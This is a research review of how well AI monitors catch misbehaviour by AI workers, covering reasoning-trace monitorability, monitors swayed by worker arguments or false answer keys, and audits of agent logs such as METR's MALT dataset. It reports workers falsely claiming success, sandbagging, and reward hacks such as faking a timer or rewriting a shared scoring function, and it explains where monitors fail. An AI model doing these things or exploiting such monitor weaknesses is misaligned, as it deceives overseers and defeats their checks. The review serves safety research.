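Korbak and colleagues argue that a model needs to reason in writing only on hard tasks. If so, simple misconduct may leave no sign in its written reasoning.

A worker's written reasoning may not reveal misconduct that takes little thought. In Flaky-tools, one of OpenAI's outcome tests, the researchers made tasks impossible by removing an image the worker needed or by making all its tools fail. The misconduct was to claim that the job was done, or to hide that it couldn't be. Such a lie takes no calculation, and Guan and colleagues found real cases in which the trace showed no sign of it. In the other outcome tests, the misses they examined seemed to come from wrong labels. Monitors also did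 very badly on a test of sycophancy, in which the worker judges whether the person in a real-life anecdote behaved badly and may lean towards the user's opinion. A model probably doesn't need to write much to lean that way.

A difficult task doesn't guarantee an informative trace, however. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) shows that monitoring can fail on tasks where the worker needs the trace. The paper argues that a trace can't reflect every detail of a model's computation, so a useful one has to name the key factors behind the answer. Suppose the expense worker has thirty receipts in three currencies. It may have to write out the subtotals to get the sum right, but it doesn't have to write why it picked one day's exchange rate over another's. A monitor could then easily check the arithmetic but would have no explanation for the choice of rate, which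 is the key factor in this case.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives a more exact version of what the trace must contain. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the trace and $O$ the worker's output. The conditional mutual information

$$I(Z;O \mid X)$$

is the amount by which reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output, for a reader who already knows the prompt. Successful monitoring requires it to be above zero. Say a worker cheats on half its runs at some task. In 80% of the runs where it cheats, it writes that it is going to, and it never writes this otherwise. Before reading the trace, the monitor faces one bit of uncertainty, the same as for a coin toss. The trace removes about 0.61 bits of it on average. If the worker wrote the same bland paragraph on every run, the trace would remove nothing, and even a perfect monitor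 would gain nothing by reading it.

In this framework, whether the worker misbehaved depends only on the prompt and the output, as when code bypasses a test, so a perfect monitor that saw both wouldn't need the trace. The trace helps real monitors because reading a sentence about a planned cheat is much easier than working out what the code does. But if the question is *why* the worker answered "C", even a perfect monitor that saw only the answer couldn't tell whether the worker calculated it or copied it from a hint, because the answer looks the same either way.

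### Missing reasons and misread ones

A monitor can fail in two ways. The AI being monitored may leave out what drove its decision, or it may write it down and the monitor may not recognise it. A better monitor helps only with the second problem.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, tried to measure both. They gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions in maths, science and ethics, and added misleading cues such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". One AI judge looked for any mention of the cue, and a separate monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, looked for misbehaviour. The researchers then combined the rates as follows.

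| What they wanted to measure | How they calculated it | Average for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Influence that the worker doesn't mention | share of answers that switched to the cue × share of responses that don't mention it | 15.8% to 23.4% |
| Influence that the monitor misses | share of answers that switched to the cue × share of responses without a flag | 1.2% to 3.6% |
| Flags on answers that resisted the cue | share of answers that stayed the same × share of responses with a flag | 30.6% to 58.7% |

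The workers often appear to leave the cue unmentioned, and the monitor appears to raise far too many false alarms. But the calculation doesn't support the claim that the monitor nearly always detects the cue's influence. It multiplies two overall rates, which gives the share of cases that meet both conditions only if the conditions are independent. If they were, the monitor would flag swayed and unswayed answers equally often, which would make it useless.

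For the largest model, about 20% of answers switched to the cue, and the figure for missed influence was 2.5%. Working backwards shows that the monitor must have flagged about 87% of the model's responses. A monitor that flagged 87% of responses at random would have got the same score. The results show that the monitor flags far too much, as Yang and colleagues say, but they don't show how well it recognises influence when the worker has written it down.

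In one example, the worker wrote openly that it had relied on a misleading piece of metadata in the prompt, and the monitor classed this as reasonable use of the information. In another, the worker made up a plausible justification for its answer without mentioning the misleading cue that suggested it, but the monitor still flagged the response.

The worker most often left a cue unmentioned when the cue offered information it wasn't supposed to use. For these cues, the calculated figure for unmentioned influence ranged from 29% to 45%. When the researchers applied eight methods of shortening or lengthening the reasoning of one small model, longer responses tended to mention the cue more often (a correlation of 0.63). Eight methods on one model are thin evidence, but the result agrees with OpenAI's results on length.

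Planted cues are artificial, and a worker might disclose its influences more often in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found misleading traces on naturally worded factual questions and maths problems, though rarely. It recommends using traces to flag unreliable answers rather than to certify good ones. That seems right for monitors in general, because a sentence such as "Let's hack" is strong evidence of a fault, while its absence is only weak evidence that the work is sound.

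### Evidence in the text that monitors overlook

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues looked for cases where reading the reasoning trace isn't enough. They built nine tasks. In most of them, a monitor has to predict what a model will do next, detect the effect of a change to its prompt, or judge how typical a run is of that model. In one task, the monitor predicts whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In another, a user repeatedly tells Google's Gemma 3 27B that its answer is wrong, and the monitor predicts whether the model's next response will use a command that supposedly deletes the model. In a third, the monitor estimates how undecided a model is between possible answers partway through its reasoning.

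The researchers compared GPT-5.2 as a monitor with much simpler classifiers they trained on labelled examples. One classifier used only word frequencies in the trace. Others, called probes, used the worker's internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The simpler methods beat the best GPT-5.2 monitor on six of the nine tasks.

GPT-5.2 did worst at predicting when the reasoning would stop. The right answer was "soon" in half the cases, but the monitors that gave yes-or-no verdicts answered "soon" in at least 97% of them. The monitors that gave scores answered "soon" in up to 93%, even after the researchers tuned their thresholds. All the simpler classifiers did far better, including the one that counted words. Because the word counter used the same text as GPT-5.2, its success shows that the trace contained the evidence. The probes' success doesn't show this, since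 activations can hold information that never reaches the text.

Ivanova and colleagues chose tasks that were difficult for GPT-5.2, and the classifiers had training examples for each one, so the six-out-of-nine result doesn't estimate how often a simple classifier would beat an AI monitor at ordinary work. Better prompting doesn't seem to be an easy fix, though. In *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, a later version of the study, monitors with optimised prompts often did no better than chance, and neither did human reviewers.

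*A False Average* (2026) found a similar gap inside a monitor. A probe trained on the monitor's own activations could pick out hacks that the monitor's verdict had missed. A control experiment showed that it cannot be inferred from the probe's success that the monitor had detected the hacks and failed to report them, but the probe is still useful as an extra detector. Information from outside the trace also helped substantially.

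*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested 22 models as monitors on 3,010 cases and found large differences between them. Models that missed less misbehaviour generally raised more false alarms. The researchers then trained a small model on a separate set of labelled examples. It got better at detecting the kinds of misbehaviour in its training data, but the improvement carried over poorly to specification gaming, in which a worker satisfies the wording of its goal but defeats the purpose. Similarly, a company with years of corrected expense claims could train a good classifier for familiar errors, but it would have few examples of a new trick to train on.

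### When an explanation removes a correct flag

A reasoning trace can also make a monitor less accurate by giving it reasons to accept a wrong answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, AI judges assessed answers to factual and mathematical questions, with or without the reasoning behind them. Weak judges often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning. Strong judges benefited somewhat from the reasoning, but convincing-looking arguments misled them too.

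OpenAI's success with GPT-4o need not conflict with this, because the monitor mostly had to notice statements of intent, not judge whether an argument was correct. Seeing the reasoning also doesn't always make a monitor more likely to accept the work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a detailed trace made overseers flag sound work more often.

Text outside the trace can mislead a monitor too. Guan and colleagues mention a few cases during training in which the worker's final response, apparently designed to fool the model grading the work, fooled OpenAI's monitors. A monitor that saw only the trace would not have read that response, so Guan and colleagues suggest combining monitors that see different parts of the record.

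In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Krishnan (2026) tested what happens when the worker can reply to the monitor. The 150 cases covered purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and disclosures about AI models. In each, the worker had some evidence for its decision but not enough to meet the policy. The monitor first gave a private verdict. In most versions of the test, the worker then replied and the monitor gave a final verdict.

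In one case, a worker wanted to certify an AI model that had passed its overall performance threshold but did badly on support for small businesses. The policy required either disclosing such a weakness or having an approved plan to deal with it. The monitor correctly objected that the evidence didn't settle the matter. The worker conceded the gap but offered no new evidence, only the careful-sounding argument that it was reasonable to certify the model with a disclosure and leave the weakness to follow-up testing.

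Without special instructions, monitors gave in to such replies in 12% of cases, changing a correct objection into approval, sometimes with caveats. When Krishnan added a reminder to stay independent, accept legitimate clarification, and not treat confidence or polish as evidence, the rate fell to 4%. All the remaining failures concerned disclosures about AI models, mostly where the monitor had the raw evidence and the worker could read the monitor's full reasoning, and so could aim its reply at the exact objection.

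When the worker couldn't reply, the monitor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. This fits Krishnan's view that the reply causes the failures, but the sample is small. If the true rate were 11%, roughly the overall rate of wrong approvals without the reminder, the chance of seeing none would still be about 5%. The drop from 12% to 4% must also involve only a handful of cases, given the size of the whole test. METR has reported that agents adopted a worker's view after analysing its logs, a related problem that arose without any back-and-forth.

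Krishnan suggests a stricter rule for changing a verdict. If the monitor objects that a requirement lacks support, it may approve the decision only when the worker supplies evidence for that requirement, or when the monitor withdraws the requirement and explains why. He recognizes a drawback, since a good explanation sometimes changes what existing evidence means. If the monitor flags the expense worker's £73 payment, the worker might point out that one receipt shows the date the card was charged, and that the meal was the day before. That could be a good answer even though it relies on a receipt the monitor had already seen.

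The test can't measure how often the reminder would make a monitor reject an answer like that, because every case started without enough evidence to justify approval. A monitor that never withdrew an objection would have scored perfectly on wrongly withdrawn objections while keeping all its false alarms. Some deployed systems go further and withhold the worker's explanations from the monitor, which protects it from bad excuses but also deprives it of good explanations.

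## Checking a written argument for its first false step

A worker can reach the right result by a false step. Suppose the employee in the expense example had claimed only the £35 lunch. The worker would still have written that the limit is £40 per meal, but it would have paid the correct amount, £35. A monitor that checked only the payment would not catch the misreading until somebody claimed two meals on one day. To find it sooner, a monitor has to check the argument as well as the conclusion.

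Yeadon and colleagues tested how well AI monitors find the first false step in a written argument. From the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions, they kept the 79 that took several steps of reasoning and had one exact answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved these in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions. All the errors are the models' own. 130 solutions have a correct answer and no false step, 83 have a wrong answer, and 24 have a correct answer but contain a false step.

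The models wrote these solutions on request and for a reader, so the steps are closer to a decision log than to a raw reasoning trace. The solutions probably leave out much of what the models tried and dropped before writing.

### Deciding which step is false

The first false step is the earliest numbered step that makes a false claim about the question, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier steps. It need not be the step that makes the final answer wrong. In an example the annotators had, a body is released from height R, but step 2 of the solution puts the height at 2R, and the later steps use 2R consistently. Step 7 contains a separate mistake that determines the final number, but step 2 is still the first false step. Under this rule, annotators don't have to judge which error made the answer wrong, which they would probably agree on even less.

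In the physics study, trying an approach and dropping it isn't an error, but a false claim made along the way is, even if the solution later corrects it. Leaving out a derivation isn't an error as long as what follows is true. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is stricter and requires each step of a mathematical proof to be sufficiently supported as well as correct. A monitor that objects to a gap in a proof would be right by that standard, but the same objection would be a false alarm in the physics study. False-positive rates from the two tests therefore aren't comparable.

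Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, GPT-5.5 argued against its labels, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also produced its own labels, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing all of this. The study's lead author then merged the physicists' labels with the AI models' and settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The procedure is careful, but GPT-5.5 had written a third of the solutions it helped label.

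The physicists and the AI models agreed on whether the final answer was correct for 95.6% of the solutions they had both labelled, and on whether there was any false step for 79.3%. Where both named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected from picking steps at random. People disagreed with each other about as much in a pilot with six annotators, where pairs agreed on the exact step 43% of the time, or 64% if a neighbouring step counted as a match.

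Often either of two neighbouring steps could reasonably be labelled the first false one. Suppose the expense worker had noted at step 3 that it would check the two meals separately. One reader would call that the first false step, and another would choose the false limit at step 4. So we can't expect a monitor to match the label every time. The disagreement about whether a solution contains any error is more troubling, because if careful labellers differ on one solution in five, some of the monitors' apparent false alarms may be real errors that the final labels missed.

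### Eight monitors without the answer

Each monitor read the question, the numbered solution and the labelling rules. It returned a verdict, the number of the first false step, its confidence that there was an error, and a one-sentence reason. In this first test, its input did not include the correct answer.

| Monitor | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.972 | 0.078 | 0.525 | 0.473 |
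| Qwen3-32B | 0.676 | 0.380 | 0.528 | 0.514 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.343 | 0.736 | 0.540 | 0.536 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.648 | 0.543 | 0.595 | 0.570 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.426 | 0.837 | 0.632 | 0.642 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.644 | 0.702 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.769 | 0.822 | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| Fable 5 | 0.726 | 0.961 | 0.844 | 0.901 |

The models' average balanced accuracy was 0.637, where guessing gives 0.5. That average depends heavily on which models the researchers picked, since three barely beat guessing and two did far better than the rest.

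DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the highest recall in the table and the lowest balanced accuracy. Its recall is high because it flagged 94.5% of all solutions, including 92% of the sound ones. Fewer than half of its flags were right, which is about what random selection would achieve, since 45% of the solutions are faulty. Its confidence scores didn't separate faulty solutions from sound ones either, with an AUROC slightly below chance.

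Anthropic's Fable 5 caught 72.6% of the faulty solutions and flagged only 3.9% of the sound ones. About 94% of its flags in this test were right. If 1% of solutions were faulty and these two rates stayed the same, only 16% of its flags would be right.

The output format may have hurt some monitors' performance. The monitors had to return only a short data record, with the verdict first and the reason last. A model that reasons before it answers could work through the physics first. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B don't do this, so they had to give a verdict before writing anything about the solution.

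Naming the false step was much harder than noticing that there was one. On average, the monitors named the exact step in 26.1% of the faulty solutions, flagged a step too early in 15% and too late in 21%, and flagged nothing in 38%. Most of the misplaced flags were more than one step away from the error. Accepting a neighbouring step raises the monitors' score by 11 percentage points, less than the 14 points it would add for a monitor that placed its flags at random. Unclear labels explain part of the monitors' low score. On the 19 solutions where the physicists, the AI labellers and the final label all named the same step, the monitors found it 38% of the time, though these are presumably the most obvious errors in the set.

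A monitor that has to stop a worker in time can't wait for the conclusion, so Yeadon and colleagues also showed the monitors each solution one step at a time and hid the rest. Average balanced accuracy fell to 0.614 and exact localisation to 19.6%. Fable 5's specificity stayed about the same, at 0.967, so its false alarms didn't accumulate over these solutions, which typically had about a dozen steps.

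### What a monitor gains from knowing the answer

Benchmarks come with answer keys, and researchers often give the monitor the correct answer. A monitor in use rarely has it, because a company that already knew the answer would have little need for the AI being monitored. Yeadon and colleagues measured what difference having the answer makes.

| What the monitor received | Balanced accuracy | Named the exact step |
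|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0.637 | 26.1% |
| The correct answer, with a warning that it might be wrong | 0.712 | 29.1% |
| The correct answer, with an assurance that it was correct | 0.796 | 37.9% |
| The same, but only after giving a first verdict | 0.783 | 41.8% |

When the monitors were given an answer and assured it was correct, they caught more faulty solutions and raised fewer false alarms. Nearly all the additional solutions they caught had a wrong final answer, which a monitor can detect by comparing the two answers without reading the physics. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the monitors got better at checking arguments. Recall on solutions with a wrong final answer rose by 30 percentage points, and every monitor then caught between 86% and 99% of them. Qwen3-32B, which had previously performed close to chance, caught 96%.

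On the 24 solutions that reached the correct answer despite a false step, average recall fell from about 52% to 44%. The decline may be chance, because with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3. The prompt had told the monitors that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

A rule that ignores the argument and flags a solution only if its final answer is wrong would catch 83 of the 107 faulty solutions and raise no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 0.888. That is higher than Fable 5's score without the answer, but the rule would miss all 24 errors in solutions with correct final answers and could never identify a false step. A monitor may therefore score well on a test that supplies the answer without being able to follow an argument. When Yeadon and colleagues looked only at solutions with correct answers,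 average balanced accuracy was 0.586 without the assured answer and 0.597 with it. With the assured answer, the monitors raised fewer false alarms on sound solutions but passed more of the faulty ones.

The table makes the correct answer look more helpful for placing the flag than it was, because a monitor that flags more faulty solutions has more chances to name the right step. Of the faulty solutions they flagged, the monitors placed the flag correctly in about 42% without the answer and 45% with it. With the answer, they also placed the flag too late in 35% of faulty solutions, up from 21% without it. They may have started from the solution's wrong answer and worked backwards until they met a problem, but the experiment can't confirm this.

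In the last row of the table, the monitors could revise their verdicts after seeing the answer. They then flagged 94% of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously passed, but only 18% of the ones with a hidden error. They also withdrew some flags. Monitors sometimes change a verdict merely because they are asked again, so the researchers subtracted the withdrawals that occurred when the researchers asked for a second look without showing the answer. Seeing the answer added 41 percentage points to the withdrawal rate on sound solutions, where withdrawing was right, and 19 points on solutions with a hidden error, where the original flag had been correct.

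### The errors behind the correct answers

Few of the 24 hidden errors damaged the argument. In eight, the false claim was later corrected or was part of an approach that was abandoned. One solution gave the rank of a matrix as one, but a calculation several steps later gave the correct rank. In seven, the false claim was about something the question hadn't asked for. In another seven, the answer happened not to depend on the error. One of these solutions included a spurious factor of plus or minus one twice, and the two factors cancelled.

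Only two solutions reached the correct answer by an argument that didn't support it. One question asked in part whether a mute on a violin's bridge moves a resonance frequency up or down. The model answered "down", reasoning that the amplitude decreases. A lower amplitude doesn't imply a lower frequency, but the mute's added mass does lower the frequency too. The other question asked how many values in a series lie below 14. The model treated two of the values as identical, although they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was still right.

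These two solutions are the study's closest examples of work that looks fine but isn't, which is the case that matters for reward hacking. The monitors caught them 88% of the time without the answer and 56% of the time with it, but two solutions are too few to establish a general rate. For the other 22, a reviewer might not want to hear about a slip that the solution had already repaired. A monitor that ignored such a slip would score lower in this study but might be more useful in practice.

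The labels for this group are also the least certain. The lead author had to settle 16 of the 24. Because the labellers knew the correct answers, they may have overlooked subtle errors in solutions that reached those answers, as the monitors did.

### Swapping the answer

Solutions with right and wrong answers may differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the answer. Yeadon and colleagues therefore kept each solution unchanged and varied only the answer they presented to the monitor as correct. They ran this experiment on all the monitors except Kimi K3.

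For 82 solutions with a wrong answer, the monitors were told that the wrong answer was correct. Their flagging rate was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer. It was also 38.9 points lower than when they had no answer, so the false information left them worse at catching errors than no information did.

Given a false answer, the monitors missed even errors that they had found without one. In 177 cases, a monitor given no answer had correctly identified the first false step. The monitors passed 98 of these solutions as correct when given a false answer, compared with 2 when given the true answer.

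The researchers then gave the monitors 50 sound solutions, each with another model's wrong answer to the same question presented as the correct one. False alarms rose by 58.0 percentage points. In 165 of the 199 new false alarms, the monitors called a sound step in the middle of the argument false, when they could have reported that the solution's answer disagreed with the one supplied. A reviewer who received such a flag would have a specific step to investigate and no indication that the supplied answer was wrong.

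Stronger monitors were no more reliable when given a false answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84% of the faulty solutions when it was given no answer, but 27% when it was given a false answer that matched the solution's. Fable 5's rate fell from 83% to 19%.

Some of this behaviour is reasonable. In this set, 45% of all solutions are faulty, compared with 16% (24 of 154) of those with a correct answer, so a monitor that relies on the answer key should be less likely to flag a solution that matches it. But a solution can match the key and still contain a false step, and the monitor was capable of finding that step in those 98 cases. Passing them is hard to defend when the instructions were to check every step.

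Answer keys can also be wrong by accident. Among the 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. They corrected the key for the questions they kept. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built HLE-Verified, a revised version of the same benchmark, to deal with its ambiguous questions and wrong answers. If a worker repeats a mistake in the key, the monitor gets the same kind of false reassurance that the experiment supplied. Similarly, if a company gave its expense monitor an outdated table of approved amounts, the monitor might well pass payments that repeated the table's mistakes and find imaginary faults in correct ones.

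### Errors in economics papers

Recall is far higher in a study of AI-written economics papers. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) set out to check 1,000 papers that their project had generated between January and April 2026. Each paper estimates the effect of a policy such as a tax, subsidy or law. Reading them all by hand would have cost too much, so the researchers first had to find out whether an AI could do it.

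CRED, short for Classification of Research Errors and Defects, is a codebook that lists the kinds of error a monitor should look for. The researchers who wrote it also built a benchmark on it. For example, a paper might state that it used panel data from the US Census Bureau, ran a particular type of regression, and found an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. A good monitor should catch any of those claims that is false. The researchers don't present the codebook as complete, and the benchmark measures only errors that fit it.

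The study's best monitor, Codex 5.6 Sol, missed 1% of the errors in July 2026. The best models in February had missed one in six, and the first reasoning models, about eighteen months before the study, had missed more than two in three. The lowest price at which a monitor finds half the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99% comes from papers with a single known error each. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also tested some monitors on papers with two, and found that recall drops when a paper contains several errors. These fixed numbers suggest that the researchers planted the errors, since natural mistakes vary in number. The 99% also seems to be a best case, since papers with only one error may be uncommon. When the two economists had an AI monitor check all 1,000 papers, it reported errors in every one and severe errors in 842, according to a passage from *The Economist* quoted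 by Cowen (2026) in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*.

How much to trust those 842 depends on precision, which the benchmark's known errors can't measure by themselves. If a monitor reports something other than the known error, that may be a false alarm or a real mistake nobody knew about. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert, Bente Presse, judge whether findings from Codex 5.5 high were valid. That model had the best recall when they chose it, but she didn't judge findings from the newer model that reached 99%. The 99% therefore has no matching precision figure, and the newer model might have gained some of its recall by reporting more.

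Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the monitors' confidence scores too poorly calibrated for deciding which papers a person could safely skip.

A long list of errors reported by an AI may include false alarms. The organisers of an AI search of published astrophysics papers announced 872 "major errors" found with Claude Opus 5.5, most of them uncorrected. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, reports that the astrophysicist Paul Torrey looked at a few that concerned papers he knew. The first item on the list was a claim that simulations agree with observations, which Torrey thought was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and so not an error. A few hand-picked items don't give a false-alarm rate for the whole list, but they do show that the 872 findings shouldn't be read as a count of errors.

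### Why the two results are so far apart

The 99% in economics came from the best of 80 configurations, so the fair comparison is with the best physics monitors rather than their average. The gap is still wide, with Gemini 3.1 Pro catching 77% of the faulty physics solutions and Fable 5 catching 73%.

Part of it may come from the number of attempts. A physics monitor gave one verdict on each solution and named one step. A monitor that reviews a paper can list many problems, and a longer list is more likely to include the known error. In an exercise with *The Economist* that Cowen also quotes, the verification firm Refine used several AI models and a human reviewer to check 100 papers accepted by leading economics journals. It flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

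If CRED contains planted errors, they may also be easier to find. Suppose a researcher changes the final payment in a correct expense record from £40 to £73. The payment now contradicts the earlier steps, and a monitor could spot this without knowing the policy. But if the worker itself misreads the policy at step 4, all the later steps agree with the misreading. A codebook also helps because it describes the kinds of errors to look for. The physics monitors had only a general definition of a false claim, and the questions were hard enough that the workers, all frontier models at the time, got about a third of them wrong.

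Studies of natural errors in research papers have found much lower recall. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) collected 91 errors that had led to the correction or retraction of 83 published papers, and no model found more than about 21% of them. Those models were from roughly the same period as the ones that found about 30% of the errors in CRED, so the models' age could explain most of the gap between 21% and 99%.

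A more recent result is harder to explain by the age of the models. Alexis Akira Toda, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), gave several AI models four published papers in economic theory, each with an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. ChatGPT Pro sometimes constructed counterexamples and corrected proofs, but no model located a true error without substantial human guidance, even though some models' training data may have included the corrections. The experiments covered only four papers and predate Codex 5.6 Sol's result. Still, an error in a proof is more like a false step in physics than a misreported regression, and the monitors again had trouble finding where the argument fails.

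The two main studies used different models, errors, instructions and scoring, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the gap in results, or conclude that AI monitors can check economics but not physics. The physics results also don't show the limit of what monitors can do now, because Codex 5.6 Sol wasn't among the eight models tested. Running it on the same 237 solutions, without giving it the answers, would show how much of the gap is due to the model.

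## Auditing long logs of AI agents

A monitor can read a physics solution or an economics paper in one go, but an AI agent's log is often too long for that. The log contains the agent's reasoning, its tool calls (such as commands and searches) and everything the tools return, which may include whole files and web pages. An agent that works for days can produce a log of millions of tokens, which is usually more than fits in a model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once). Someone then has to decide which parts the monitor reads, and in what form.

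### Splitting, summarising and searching

The simplest method is to split the log into chunks and have the monitor judge each one. Suppose the expense worker handles a month of claims in a single run and misreads the meal policy on the first day. A monitor that reads only the ninth chunk sees payments that match the limit the worker keeps repeating. METR's monitors work on chunks, and each chunk includes the first five messages of the log to explain the task. That would help if the policy came with the instructions, but not if the worker looked it up later. Splitting also gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm on a faultless run, as checking every step does.

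A summary can cover the whole run, but the model that writes it has to choose what matters before anyone knows what the fault is. METR tested a mild form of summarization by having a model cut reasoning traces to at most half their length, and its monitors did about as well on these as on the originals. They also coped with traces that a model had made vague, filled with digressions or written in a mixture of languages. Reducing a million tokens to a page would be a much harsher test. In METR's test, the prompt for the summaries asked for all the key information, and the monitors could still see the worker's actions.

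Searching logs for keywords takes less work than reading them in full, but the auditor has to know what to look for. METR found some cases of cheating by searching logs for words like "exploit" and "hack". That search would miss an honest mistake, such as misreading a limit on meal expenses, because the agent wouldn't use those words.

### METR's labelled runs

To find out how well its monitors worked, METR needed logs whose faults it already knew. In October 2025 it released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a collection of 10,919 runs by 21 models on software and research tasks. It concentrates on two behaviours:

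- Reward hacking, in MALT's sense, means trying to bypass a task's constraints or ignoring its instructions. One worker had to make a training script run faster, and submitted the original model without training it.
- Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one could. One worker planned to make reasoning errors so that it would pass for a weaker model.

An attempt counts even if it fails.

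| Type of run | Number |
|---|---|
| Unprompted reward hacking | 103 |
| Unprompted giving up with ample resources left | 32 |
| Other unprompted behaviour, such as hardcoding answers or noticing the test | 49 |
| Runs prompted to show behaviour like sandbagging | 1,505 |
| Harmless runs, reviewed by people | 1,014 |
| Presumably harmless runs, not reviewed | 8,229 |

Some of the unprompted runs have more than one label. METR's staff and contractors reviewed the 1,014 harmless runs and every run labelled with one of the behaviours. They estimate that 6% of the unreviewed runs are mislabelled, so even a perfect monitor might appear to raise false alarms on up to 6% of them. METR reports its monitors' results only for the reviewed runs.

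METR found the reward hacking in MALT through unusual scores, keyword searches and AI classifiers, followed by a manual check. Any hacks these methods missed aren't in MALT, so it can't show how often monitors would catch the least noticeable ones.

The sandbagging examples are more artificial. METR found no severe cases in ordinary runs, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag without getting caught in its code or outputs. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, which would have made the sandbagging too easy to detect. METR had another model edit the mentions out, so that "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". It put the harmless traces through the same procedure so that the monitor couldn't identify sandbagging runs by signs of editing. The model is still very frank in the edited traces, and METR warns that the prompted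 examples are often obvious.

The monitors scored each chunk from 0 to 10 and gave a reason. The best AUROCs were 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR estimated that it had time to handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. These figures come from comparing each behaviour with entirely harmless runs. A monitor in use would also have to score runs that are questionable in some other way.

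Hiding the reasoning trace from the monitor made sandbagging harder to detect but made little difference for reward hacking. A hack usually has to appear in the code, whereas a deliberately wrong answer can look the same as an honest mistake. However, OpenAI found that the trace helped a lot in detecting reward hacking too, and METR had too few hacking runs with visible traces to settle whether it does.

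In one surprising miss, a worker that had to speed up a program altered the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real running time. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the worker had made valid improvements without "mocking timers". A reviewer who read only that explanation would have thought the monitor had checked the clock.

METR also found that its monitors rarely gave scores in the middle of the scale. If nearly all scores are 0 or 10, changing the threshold from 3 to 7 has almost no effect, so a company can't finely adjust the trade-off between misses and false alarms.

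### Newer monitors on the same runs

A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had used, and with the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

All the monitors recognised one case in which OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving programming problems. The model noticed that it shared a software library with the grader, and it changed the scoring function to pass every submission. It wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would then give it 100%. The monitors missed some trickier cases.

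Detection of reward hacking improved on METR's 87%, but detection of sandbagging barely improved, from METR's 78% to 80%. This may be because some of the logs don't contain enough evidence, in which case a better monitor won't help much. METR had warned that real sandbagging could look just like the work of a weaker model. Some of the labels are also debatable, since an agent can appear to sandbag for innocent reasons.

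Hall and Thompson also tried to test Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both models refused to label the logs. The researchers suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they wanted to stay close to METR's. Fable 5 was the best of the eight monitors in the physics study, so a refusal can rule out a very capable monitor. A company also has to decide how to treat logs that its monitor won't judge, because if the software counts a refusal as a pass, recall falls without anyone noticing.

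MALT's runs come from test tasks, so Hall and Thompson added a second dataset of risky behaviour by agents working for real users. They found that the harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to sort through. They conclude that the monitors they could test don't seem feasible where catching nearly every case is very important, but they consider them extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is.

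It seems possible to estimate how common faults are from a monitor's flags, as long as its false-positive rate is known precisely. When faults are rare, a small error in that rate can make the estimate badly wrong. A monitor for rare behaviour is therefore much more useful with a false-positive rate well below 5%, even if nobody acts on its individual flags.

### Counting severe cases in real coding sessions

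Transluce, a research organisation, tried to achieve such a low rate in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026. It studied 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public SWE-chat dataset and the rest from its own staff's use of coding agents. One AI judge looked for overselling, where the worker's messages would make a user think the work was more complete or better tested than the log supports. Another looked for monitor evasion, where the worker weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission.

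Transluce gave Claude Fable a rough description of each behaviour and some annotated sessions, and had it write detailed instructions for a judge. The researchers edited the instructions and ran the judges on 100 random sessions. They then checked some of the cases marked severe, compared the verdicts with a small set of hand labels, and rewrote the instructions. After several rounds of this, they had GPT-5.6 Sol argue that the behaviour was absent from each case marked severe and then decide whether the original verdict should stand. They reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again. The final judge was Claude Opus 5.

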